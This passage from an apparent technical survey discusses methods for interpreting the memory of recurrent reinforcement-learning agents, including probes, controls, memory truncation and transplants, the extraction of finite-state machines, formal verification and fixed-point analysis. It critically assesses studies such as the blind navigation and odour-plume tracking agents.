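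In one recording, an entry became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent collected it. The entry seems to record that the health pack is still to be fetched, but with 128 entries and hundreds of steps, one may match almost any interval by chance, so the pattern needs checking on new episodes. Even an entry that always matches may not affect the agent's actions, and Jaunet and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which entries are responsible for decisions. The tool is useful for finding hypotheses, which then need other tests.

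### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) ran a series of such tests on agents with neither images nor a map-shaped memory. The agent has to walk to a point in a simulated copy of a real house. At each step, it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading (all relative to where it started), its previous action, and a signal for being within half a metre of the goal. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in 2,000 steps or fewer.

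The agent has no camera or touch sensor, so it can detect a wall only by walking into it, when its position changes less than it should. Because its current position is always available to it, it needs memory mainly to store where the obstacles are.

The policy is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit has an output and a cell state, so the memory has 3 × 512 × 2 = 3,072 entries. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in the network's design or training refers to maps.

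The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses that were new to them, but their paths were inefficient. The study measures efficiency by SPL, which is the shortest possible distance divided by the distance walked, or zero if the agent fails. The agents averaged 62.9%, which is about what an agent scores if it walks 16 metres when 10 would do. A handwritten rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. The trained agents also spent most of their time following walls.

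### A probe for collisions

Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from the memory whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Its accuracy on held-out data was 98%. They then retrained it with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and kept only the ten entries with the largest weights. Using only these ten of the 3,072 entries, the probe was still 96% accurate.

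No single observation contains this information, because detecting a collision requires comparing two positions. The probe therefore shows that the memory holds the result of a computation over time, in a compact and accessible form. The study compared the probe's accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing. Always giving the more common answer would be a stricter baseline, because it could score well above 50% if collisions are rare.

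One could test whether the agent also uses these ten entries by holding them at their average values during an episode and checking whether it still follows walls. However, the other 3,062 entries may contain a second copy of the same information.

### What an untrained memory contains

A small example shows why a probe can succeed even on a network with random weights. Take a memory with a single entry and the update

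$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + o_t$$

where 0.9 is an arbitrary weight that no training has adjusted. In the corridor task, let a left arrow be $+1$, a right arrow $-1$, and the blank wall and the junction 0. If the corridor is ten steps long, the memory at the junction is

| First arrow | Second arrow | Memory at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.596 |
| Right | Left | 0.031 |
| Left | Right | −0.031 |
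| Right | Right | −0.596 |

The sign of this number always matches the second arrow, so a linear probe would decode that arrow with 100% accuracy even from a network that has learned nothing.

For this reason, researchers repeat the analysis on a control, and different controls rule out different explanations:

| What the decoder receives instead of the agent's memory | What a good score would mean |
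|---|---|
| The agent's memory from another episode | The answer is predictable without any information about this episode |
| The current observation | The agent doesn't need to remember anything for the decoder to succeed |
| The memory of an untrained network that received the same observations | Random mixing of past inputs preserves enough for the decoder to succeed |

If the trained memory scores higher than all three, training has probably made the information more accessible. If it scores no higher than the untrained memory, the agent may still use the information. In the corridor, for example, an agent could leave the random memory described above unchanged, learn only to turn according to its sign, and get the best possible average reward of 0.8.

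### Cutting the memory short

To find out how far back the blind agents' memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues limited it to the last $k$ steps. Before the action at each step $t$, they set the memory at step $t-k$ to zero, ran the LSTM on only the last $k$ observations, and let the agent act on the result. With $k = 1$, the agents almost never reached the goal. Performance improved until $k$ was about 1,000 steps, in which the agents covered 89 metres on average.

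Unlike a probe, this test changes the agent's behaviour, so it shows that the agent depends on its memory, but not what information the agent lost. The time span is also less certain than it looks, because truncating the memory puts the agent in a situation it never met in training. The recurrence starts from zero in the middle of a walk, and the moves that follow may not be ones the agent would have made from that point. Some of the performance loss may come from this unfamiliar state rather than from missing information.

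Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained new agents with a fixed limit on their memory. For the same $k$, these agents did better than the truncated ones, so unfamiliarity seems to account for part of the loss. The longest limit they could feasibly train with was 256 steps, and those agents still did not match agents with unlimited memory. This is better evidence that information from more than 256 steps ago is useful, although they suspect that long limits also made training less effective. The figure of 1,000 steps comes only from the truncated agents.

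Truncation can also give the wrong idea of which observation an agent uses. Suppose an agent in the ten-step corridor remembers only the first arrow it sees. The junction is the 13th observation. With $k = 12$, the first arrow is gone, so the agent sees the second arrow first and follows it, which also earns 0.8 on average. Performance falls to 0.5 only at $k = 11$. The test correctly finds that 12 observations are enough to play this well, but the intact agent relies on the first arrow, which is not among those 12.

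### Giving the memory to a second agent

A transplant tests what a whole memory is good for, without anyone having to name its contents. When a blind agent had reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues placed a second agent at the original starting point, with the first agent's final memory as its own initial memory:

$$(h_0, c_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_T, c_T)^{\text{first}}$$

Here $h$ is the LSTM's outputs, $c$ its cell states and $T$ the first agent's last step. The second agent has the same architecture but its own weights, which the researchers trained for this task on many such memories, so it normally starts from another agent's memory. However, the experiment only tests whether the memory is sufficient for a network that has learned to read it, and the first agent may be unable to use it in the same way.

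With the transplanted memory, the second agents had an SPL of 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agents. Second agents trained with a memory of zeros scored roughly 72%, about 13 points lower than those with the real memory. One reason they still did better than the first agents is that the experiment left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Without those failures, the first agents would have averaged about 66%. The memory therefore added closer to 13 points than 22 to the SPL, and 4 points to the success rate.

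In another control, the researchers led an untrained LSTM along the first agent's path and transplanted its final memory into the second agent, which was no more useful than transplanting zeros. The random network must have retained some trace of the path, but apparently not in a form that the second agent could learn to use.

The real memory helped equally with the journey back from the goal to the start, so it is unlikely to be just a list of moves to repeat. The second agents also avoided many of the first agents' detours. They sometimes walked where the first agent had not been, which the study takes as evidence that the memory contains inferences about unexplored space. But even in episodes where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agents' outward paths were on average only 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. That is little more than one forward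 step, and walking down the middle of a corridor instead of along its wall might explain it. On the way back, the average was 0.55 metres.

In another version, the second agent received no position or heading and had to navigate from the transplanted memory and its own previous actions. It often completed journeys of up to 5 metres. The return journey was easier, partly because the agent could make progress just by turning round and walking forward.

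### Decoding a floor plan

If the agent's memory contains something like a map, another network should be able to draw it. Wijmans and colleagues trained one to turn the agent's final memory into a grid of free and blocked cells, covering everything within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area free in both the drawing and the real house by the area free in at least one of them. For example, if the drawing and the house each have 100 free cells but only 50 of them overlap, the score is 50/150, or 33%.

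The average score in new houses was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network. The trained memory contains more accessible information about the layout, but the maps are rough. The decoder is also a large non-linear network that has learned what houses look like. When an agent has walked along one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, which may come more from what the decoder has learned about corridors than from the agent's memory. The transplant is better evidence that the information is useful for navigation.

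The same analysis of agents with a depth camera shows why the control matters. Their trained memories scored 40.1%, higher than the blind agents' but lower than the 42.9% for untrained memories. Average accuracy across free and blocked cells was higher for trained memories, at 61.8% against 53.1%. Wijmans and colleagues consider these results inconclusive. They suspect that the blind agents needed a map because they had no easier way to solve the task, whereas an agent that can see the room may have little reason to remember it in detail.

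The blind agents' memories hold less information about detours than about the rest of the path. Decoders trained to recover where an agent had been a given number of steps earlier made larger errors for places on a detour that had led nowhere. This could partly explain why the second agents took shortcuts, since the memory transplanted into them contained little about the detours. Forgetting detours also makes sense for an agent that only needs to reach its goal.

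For positions 100 steps ago, the average error was 1.0 metre. Decoders given a memory from a different episode were off by 3.2 metres, so the result depends on the current episode. But the agent's current observation includes its position relative to the start. At step 100, that is enough to work out where the agent was 100 steps earlier, when it was at the start. A decoder trained on the current observation alone would show how much of the accuracy requires memory.

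### Position and planning in a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, decoded past and future positions from an agent that has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its world is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and it sees an area of 9 by 11 squares at a time. Food patches run out and slowly refill, so the agent needs to remember several. Each episode uses a new world.

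The agent's memory is a GRU with 512 entries. The researchers used a linear regression on this memory to predict how far, and in which direction, the agent's current position was from its position some steps earlier or later. They fitted the regression on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. For up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, it did better than a baseline that used the average displacement.

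In a later article on this work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the predictions of future positions "a strong indicator of planning", but these predictions may also have a simpler explanation. The agent regularly returns to its starting place, so if it is now far to the east, it will probably be further west in 100 steps. A decoder that could read only the agent's current position could predict this. Testing for a plan would require a comparison with a decoder that receives the true position and the current view, much as Chung and colleagues did for their game-playing agents.

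The agent's memory contains its position partly because the researchers trained the agent to report its position relative to the start, in addition to training it on the usual reward. When they removed this extra task, the regression did no better than the baseline, and the agents did worse in large worlds, though not in small ones. The decoding results therefore show that a memory can hold position when the agent is trained to report it, but they don't support the idea that reward alone led to this representation.

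Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that researchers should study an agent's behaviour as closely as its activations, as biologists do with animals. In a new world, their agent first walked in widening loops around its starting point, and later went straight back to food patches it had found. Agents without a recurrent memory often got stuck walking in small circles and died much sooner. These results are evidence that the agent uses its memory, and they don't depend on knowing how the memory encodes anything.

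They also fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices between known food patches. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, which they eat, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. Such a model can suggest what to look for in the memory. Recently visited patches are usually also nearby, and the model did not include distance, so the preference for recent patches may really be a preference for nearby ones.

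Behaviour alone also can't show whether an agent plans. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that an agent that walks towards food may have planned its route, or may be deciding where to go at each step. To distinguish the two, researchers would need an intervention like the edits to the Sokoban agent's plan.

### Reading and replacing a compact summary

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, both read and changed an agent's memory. Their agent keeps a detailed record of at most the last 32 steps and a summary of everything before that in only 1,024 entries. Whenever the record is full, the network writes a new summary from the old one and the record, then deletes the record.

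In one task, the agent repeatedly tries to find a hidden key and then a hidden door in a dark room of 8 by 8 squares. In another, it sees a sequence of 104 cards in four categories and has to say at every step how many cards of a given category have appeared. For each task, Wang and colleagues fitted linear regressions on the summaries from 64 runs and tested them on 256 others. The regressions recovered the card counts almost perfectly and the key's position well, but the door's position less well. Wang and colleagues state that this shows only that the information is present.

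To test whether the agent uses its summary, the researchers first reset the summary to its initial value after every 32 steps. This removed the benefit of the summary in every task. In the card task, an agent trained without a lasting summary answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, and the agent with the reset summary did much worse. Lost information can't fully explain this, because the other agent lacked it too. In training, the agent had encountered the initial summary only at the start of a task, when no cards had appeared, so after a reset it may have answered as if the count had just begun.

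A more informative test was to replace the summary with one from another run at the same point in time. Such a summary is normal for that stage of the task, so the agent stays closer to its training conditions than it does after a reset. Researchers can also predict a specific mistake, which is that the agent will act on information from the other run. In the dark room, the agent went to where the key had been in the other run far more often than it did with its own summary or a reset one. In the card task, its answers matched the counts from the other run until it next rewrote the summary.

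Unlike the second agents in the blind navigation study, the agent that received the summary had not been trained to read transplanted memories. The experiment therefore shows that the agent itself acts on the content of its summary. But replacing the whole summary changes everything in it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent uses the same directions that the regression found. One could test this by shifting the summary along those directions so that only the key's decoded position changes, and seeing where the agent goes.

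Wang and colleagues also used the card task to measure the memory's time span without disturbing the agent. They grouped the questions by how many times the agent had rewritten its summary since the first card of the relevant category. Accuracy remained high even after three rewrites, the maximum in this task. It was 98.6% on questions that depended on cards no longer in the detailed record.

A memory can also hurt an agent's performance, which is further evidence that the agent uses it. When the researchers moved the key and the door every 500 steps without resetting the summary, the agent got through a door in 34% of the new layouts. An agent without a lasting summary did so in 72%, although it couldn't remember the way afterwards. The old summary probably sends the agent to the wrong places, but this experiment doesn't show which part of the summary is responsible.

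## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

An agent in the corridor task can store its count of arrows as one of five states instead of a vector of real numbers. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that many recurrent policies similarly use their memory to track a few discrete facts. They developed a way to convert a trained policy into a Moore machine, which is sometimes small enough to draw on a page.

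A Moore machine has a finite set of states, each labelled with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and observation. At every step, the machine receives an observation, looks up the next state and takes that state's action. The observations must also come from a finite set, so the method has to turn both the memory and the observations into discrete symbols.

### From hidden states to a table

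The first step is to run the trained policy and record two vectors at every time step. One is the hidden state, and the other contains the features that the network's early layers compute from the observation. Koul and colleagues then train an autoencoder for each kind of vector:

$$b(x) = D\big(\mathrm{round}(E(x))\big)$$

A quantised bottleneck is an autoencoder with a rounding step. Its encoder $E$ compresses the vector $x$ into a code whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The rounding step sets each entry to −1, 0 or 1, and the decoder $D$ reconstructs $x$ from the rounded code.

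Rounding causes two problems in training. The usual function for keeping numbers between −1 and 1, tanh, is steep around zero, so the encoder would rarely produce a 0. Koul and colleagues use

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

instead, which has a slope of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 at zero. An input of 0.3 gives 0.08, whereas tanh would give 0.29. The other problem is that rounding has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm passes the gradient through this step as if no rounding had taken place.

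The researchers then insert both autoencoders into the policy network, one where the features enter the recurrent layer and the other where the hidden state passes to the next step. The network can now carry only what fits into a code between steps. If this makes it play worse, they fine-tune it to match the original network's action probabilities.

Next, they run the modified network and record every transition in a table with one row for each memory code and one column for each observation code. A code with 64 entries has $3^{64}$ possible values, but only those that occur in play get a row. Finally, a standard algorithm minimises the machine by merging states wherever this doesn't contradict a recorded transition or action. Observations that always have the same effect are merged too.

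Koul and colleagues first tried this on three small tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 runs. They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table gives the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest one if several tied for the best score.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
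|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine has three memory states, one for each action, but it doesn't remember anything, because each observation leads to the same state whichever state the machine was in before. A Moore machine needs at least one state per action it uses. In a Mealy machine, the other main type, the action depends on both the state and the current input, as *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) explains. A single state would therefore be enough for this policy. Needing a state per action is a particular problem when actions are continuous forces, so *A2* (2019), which extends the method to such a controller, first reduces the forces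 to a small set.

The Bowling machine, by contrast, has only one observation symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop. Koul and colleagues point out that this isn't obvious from watching the agent play.

In Breakout, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board. The machine doesn't, and waits until time runs out, because the autoencoders reconstructed this rare moment badly. The researchers had tried to cover unusual situations by making the agent choose 30% of its actions at random in part of the recorded play, but this evidently wasn't enough.

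### What minimisation can hide

Small machines turned out to be hard to interpret. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that frames leading into the same state of a minimised Pong machine showed very different situations. They argue that minimisation merges states with different meanings because it only has to preserve the machine's behaviour.

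For example, suppose an agent in the corridor task counts the arrows, turns towards the side with more of them, and turns left if there is one of each. Its machine has six states for walking forward and two for turning left or right. A dash marks a combination that never occurs.

| State | Belief in "left" | After a left arrow | After a right arrow | At a wall | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
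| Start | 0.5 | One left | One right | – | – |
| One left | 0.8 | Two left | One of each | – | – |
| One right | 0.2 | One of each | Two right | – | – |
| Two left | 0.941 | – | – | Two left | Turn left |
| One of each | 0.5 | – | – | One of each | Turn left |
| Two right | 0.059 | – | – | Two right | Turn right |

"One left" and "two left" represent different beliefs, but the algorithm can merge them because they have the same action and no column of the table has an entry for both. Their entries never share a column because a second arrow always follows the first and there is never a third. "One of each" can join them because it also leads to a left turn. "Start", "one right" and "two right" can merge as well. The four remaining states are "a left arrow has appeared", "no left arrow has appeared" and the two turns.

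The smaller machine acts exactly like the original in every possible episode, but a reader would conclude from it that the agent doesn't count arrows. An accurate value function depends on both arrows, so labelling states with the value estimate as well as the action would keep such states separate.

The two machines also predict different behavior in situations outside the task. After a left arrow and then two right arrows, an agent that kept counting would turn right, while the four-state machine would turn left because a left arrow has appeared.

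In the Atari games, nearly all of the transition table is blank. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines has 383 states and 369 observations, or 141,327 combinations, yet its next state never depended on the observation. This weakens the conclusion that a Pong policy needs no memory. If each observation code occurs at only one point in the game, the code alone determines the recorded action, whether or not the original network uses its memory.

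### Finding the decisions that matter

Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only the drawing. They replace a series of states with no branches with a single arrow, labelled with the number of steps. They unroll loops that the machine goes through only once per visit, and combine parallel arrows between two states. They can also shorten the periods at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect. Most of the remaining states are decision points, where the observation determines which state comes next. In the corridor machine, these are "start", "one left" and "one right".

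To find what distinguishes the branches at a decision point, they take one observation that leads to each branch and compare the two with integrated gradients, using one as the baseline for the other. The output they explain is the observation code just before rounding. They compute a map for each entry of the code that differs between the two observations, then average the sizes of the attributions. They call this method differential attention.

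They then use functional pruning to test whether the branches are necessary. A program removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the machine down the most used branch instead. If the average score stays within a set tolerance, the program leaves the branch out.

Pruning can change what the agent does. In the corridor, it can leave a machine that follows only the first arrow or one that follows only the second, depending on the order in which the program tries the branches. Both earn an average reward of 0.8, the same as the agent that counts. At least one decision point has to stay, because a machine that ignores both arrows earns only 0.5. Pruning therefore identifies what is needed to earn the score, which may be less than what the agent uses.

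In Pong, a machine with 384 states had a single decision point after the reductions. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. The ball starts each round in one of two very slightly different positions, depending on whether the round is odd or even, and this difference was still present at the decision point. Differential attention highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for the agent deciding how to hit the ball. When Danesh and colleagues removed all branches but one, the agent still won with the maximum score of 21.

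The same happened in all seven Atari games studied. Even in Space Invaders, where one machine had 102 decision points, removing all of them did not lower the score. Agents trained with R2D2, a different algorithm, gave the same result. A salience map that highlights the ball may correctly identify what affects the network's next state, but these results show that the effect need not serve any purpose in the game.

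The games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same frames, and a fixed sequence of actions can reproduce any score. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a network wouldn't necessarily learn such a sequence, and these networks did respond to observations. Determinism also explains how Pong could require no memory in one analysis and no observations in another. If every game is the same, each frame corresponds to one time step, so a policy can choose its actions from either the frame or the time step.

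The scores also don't show what the networks would do if the ball arrived somewhere unexpected. A fixed sequence of actions would miss it, while the original network might still hit it. Starting the game from slightly altered positions and comparing the network with its pruned machine could test this.

### When the environment is random

Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks with random variation. The table compares two of them with Space Invaders.

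| Task | Version of the machine | States | Decision points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Original | 1,700 | 102 | 1,820 |
| | Pruned | 1,314 | 0 | 1,820 |
| | Minimised | 30 | 30 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | Original | 7 | 6 | 500 |
| | Pruned | 4 | 2 | 500 |
| | Minimised | 3 | 2 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | Original | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 |
| | Pruned | 1,321 | 230 | 197.3 |
| | Minimised | 19 | 19 | 147 |

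In CartPole, a pole-balancing task run here with random starting states, the pruned machine has two decision points, one where it pushes left and one where it pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's angular velocity exceeds a threshold, and uses both the angle and the angular velocity to decide when to switch back. The machine's actions clearly depend on its observations, and a person can follow the whole policy.

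In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft by firing its engines. Pruning removed few of the decision points, and the machine had more than a thousand states, too many for anyone to understand as a whole. Individual decisions were still interpretable. For example, the first depended mainly on the craft's horizontal and vertical speeds, and most later ones depended on its distance from the ground.

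The minimised Lunar Lander machine scored 147, far below the original 204.9. Minimisation preserves behaviour only for the combinations recorded in the table. With random variation, a new episode probably reaches combinations that were left blank, where a merged state may lead to the wrong action. This would explain why the problem didn't appear in the deterministic games, where every episode repeats the recorded one.

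When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the machines became too large to analyse. Some states recurred across episodes, but most occurred in only one. The autoencoders may divide the memory too finely, so that small, irrelevant differences count as new states. Alternatively, the networks may actually store many action sequences and pick whichever best fits the current situation. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and a better autoencoder would help only if the first is correct.

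### Controllers that a program can verify

A finite-state machine can be useful even if people can't read it, because a program can check it. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) combined quantised bottlenecks with model checking. The method requires a complete model of the environment, including its transition probabilities. It pairs each environment state with each memory state of the extracted controller, which gives a finite system with known probabilities. A program can then calculate, for example, the exact probability that the controller reaches its target without a collision.

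If the result is too low, the program finds the situations that cause the failures and checks how random the controller's choices are in them. Near-random choices suggest that the network needs more training there. If the choices are definite, the program allows the controller more memory instead. The final controllers had between 2 and 16 memory states. In the largest task, with 160,000 environment states, a controller with 9 memory states reached its target safely with probability 0.98.

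Another way to obtain the memory states is to group recorded hidden states with an ordinary clustering algorithm, as *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replaced the quantised bottleneck because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with code length, and because the bottleneck can't represent random changes of memory state. They first trained a recurrent policy with reinforcement learning, then trained a second network with a fixed number of memory states to imitate the policy's actions. For comparison, they also used Alergia, an older algorithm that merges histories if the policy's recorded behaviour after them is statistically indistinguishable.

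In three of their tasks, the score is the probability of reaching a target:

| Task | Environment states | Recurrent policy | Imitating network's controller | Alergia's controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 (3 memory states) | 0.98 (6) |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 (3) | 0.85 (4) |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (3) | 0.58 (5) |

The recurrent policy's scores are estimates from simulations, whereas the controllers' scores are exact for the given model. Hudák and colleagues could also check a controller against a family of up to 12,000 related models and find the one in which it does worst. These guarantees don't extend to the network the controller imitates, or to a real environment that differs from the model.

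The number of memory states is limited evidence about the original network, because Hudák and colleagues capped it at three in advance and their training method discourages the imitating network from relying on memory. Three states are enough to play almost as well as the original network, which may distinguish many more. As with decision trees that imitate a policy, the method uses only the original network's observations and actions, not its hidden state.

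A controller with a small memory can still be hard to read. The evade task has about 158,000 observations, so a controller with three memory states needs a table of about 474,000 entries. On some harder tasks, even ten memory states weren't enough to match the recurrent policy. For one of these tasks, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of the imitating network with continuous memory. It matched the recurrent policy, so the restriction to a few memory states had caused the shortfall.

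### Checking the network itself

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, verify recurrent policies without extracting a finite-state machine. They choose a situation, such as standing next to an obstacle, generate many possible memory vectors, and count how often the policy would take an action that leads to a collision. Most random vectors could not arise in that situation, so they filter those out with a classifier trained on vectors recorded during training.

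In a 4 × 4 grid, filtering reduced the share of vectors that led to a collision from 23.9% to 1.4%. An exact calculation, feasible only for such a small task, also gave 1.4%. In an 8 × 8 grid, about 13% of the filtered vectors led to a collision, even though the agents' average reward looked good.

The method also gives a margin of error that accounts for the number of samples and the classifier's measured mistakes. The calculation doesn't weight memory vectors by how often they occur, so the 13% isn't the collision rate in normal play. The classifier can recognize only the kinds of history that appeared in training, so the method still depends on recorded rollouts. The networks were small, with 4 to 32 memory entries.

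Sometimes the task defines a machine, and a probe can test whether the network tracks the machine's state. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a linear classifier read this state from a network's hidden state with over 99% accuracy in two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. Accuracy averaged 94% and varied much more in a grid world where the required sequence was some number of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. No finite machine can handle this task for sequences of every length, because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A network can store the count as a quantity that rises and falls, which is easier to describe as continuous motion of the hidden state than as a list of states.

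## Treating the hidden state as a dynamical system

A hidden state that rises and falls with a count is easier to study as a moving point than as an entry in a table. If researchers hold the observation fixed at $o$, the update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o)$ depends only on the previous hidden state, which makes it a dynamical system.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, begin with the fixed points of this system, which are the hidden states that the update maps to themselves. A program finds them by minimising

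$$q(h) = \tfrac12\lVert f(h,o) - h\rVert^2$$

which is zero only at a fixed point. Sussillo and Barak worked in continuous time, but the method carries over to networks that update in steps. *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference* applies it in this form. The search has to start from many different hidden states because $q$ can have several minima, and researchers usually take these from recordings of the network at work.

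The search finds both stable fixed points, to which nearby states return, and saddles, which attract nearby states from most directions and repel them along a few. Running the network until it comes to rest would find only the stable ones. Sussillo and Barak also keep slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. A state that barely moves during a task can serve as a memory just as well as a fixed point.

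Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear. A small deviation $d$ from the point changes according to $d_t \approx J d_{t-1}$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to $h$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the deviation fades if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the deviation also rotates.

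For a deviation that fades, setting $|\lambda|^t = e^{-t/\tau}$ gives the time constant

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

which is the number of steps after which about 37% of the deviation is left. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives $1/0.693 = 1.4$ steps, and one of 0.99 gives $1/0.01005$, or about 100. In a corridor of ten steps, the first would leave 0.1% of a deviation and the second 90%.

### What points, lines and loops can store

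A memory with a single entry can store a choice in the corridor task. Suppose its update is

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is 1 for a left arrow, −1 for a right arrow and 0 for the blank wall. Each observation has its own fixed points:

| Observation held fixed | Fixed points | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | −0.958, 0, 0.958 | 0.17, 2, 0.17 |
| Left arrow | 0.995 | 0.02 |
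| Right arrow | −0.995 | 0.02 |

At the wall, the two outer fixed points are stable and the one at zero is unstable. A first arrow to the left moves the memory from 0 to 0.76. The second arrow comes on the next step, before the wall. If it also points left, the memory rises to 0.99, and if it points right, the memory drops to 0.48. Both values are above zero, so the memory then settles at 0.958 at the wall. An agent that turns left whenever the memory is positive therefore follows the first arrow.

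The last row of the table could be misleading, because the right arrow would drive the memory to −0.995 only if it stayed in view, and it lasts just one step. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* treats each period of constant input as a separate system with its own fixed points. This works well when inputs stay constant for a while, but an agent's observations often don't.

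Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three independent yes-or-no values, which gives eight possible memories. Brief pulses set the values. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. As the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. The saddles therefore mark the boundaries between memories, as zero does in the corridor example.

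To store a quantity, a network needs a line of fixed points instead of a few separate ones. With the update $h_t = h_{t-1} + o_t$, the eigenvalue is exactly 1 and the wall leaves every value unchanged, so the memory can hold the count of left minus right arrows. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* points out that small perturbations can destroy a continuous set of fixed points, so trained networks are unlikely to achieve this exactly, but an approximation may be good enough. Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks had to average the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two numbers. It stored them on a plane of slow points, where the hidden state drifted far too slowly to matter in a trial of about 30 seconds.

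A loop stores a phase, such as how far a walking robot is through its stride. On a stable loop, or limit cycle, the hidden state keeps going round and returns to the loop if something pushes it off. A push along the loop shifts the phase forward or back, and the shift lasts.

These early networks learned from examples of correct outputs, and training on reward may lead to different solutions. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares networks trained each way on the same decision task. Both kinds could become accurate, but those trained on reward had a significantly larger share of quasi-periodic attractors, in which the state keeps circulating without exactly repeating.

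### Agents that track odour plumes

Flying insects can follow a smell to its source even though the wind breaks the smell into patches and changes direction. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained agents to do this in a two-dimensional simulation. At each step, an agent receives two numbers for the wind relative to its body and one for the local odour concentration. A plain recurrent layer of 64 units passes its hidden state to two small networks. One controls turning and forward speed, and the other estimates the value. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, or 12 seconds. The researchers trained 14 agents and analysed the best five.

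The agents' behaviour depended mainly on how long ago they had last smelled the odour. While encounters were less than half a second apart, they flew towards the source or skimmed along the edge of the plume. After about half a second without odour, they made large movements, usually across the wind. After a second or more, they spiralled or swung from side to side. When the wind had turned by 45 degrees, agents tracking the plume flew along its centreline on average, which put them at about 45 degrees to the current wind.

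Singh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The first five to eight directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the hidden state's 64 entries. The hidden state encoded the agent's heading, the time since it last met the plume, and running averages of the odour concentration and of the number of encounters. Linear fits for the average concentration over roughly the last third of a second reached an $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.92, while those for encounters over about two seconds reached only 0.51 to 0.71.

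To see whether these four quantities matter, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the agent's actions. Adding the quantities to the current observation raised the classifier's accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points. The quantities therefore help predict behaviour, but the classifier received their true values, and the researchers did not edit the hidden state. The heading also needs a control, because in steady wind the current wind reading reveals much of it without memory.

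The search found no fixed points, but at least one must exist for any constant input. The tanh function keeps every entry of the hidden state between −1 and 1, and by Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from such a cube into itself has a fixed point. That point may be unstable, or far from any state the agents visit. It could still be informative, since Sussillo and Barak had used an unstable fixed point in the middle of each loop to explain how a network produces sine waves, and the eigenvalues at that point predicted the wave's frequency.

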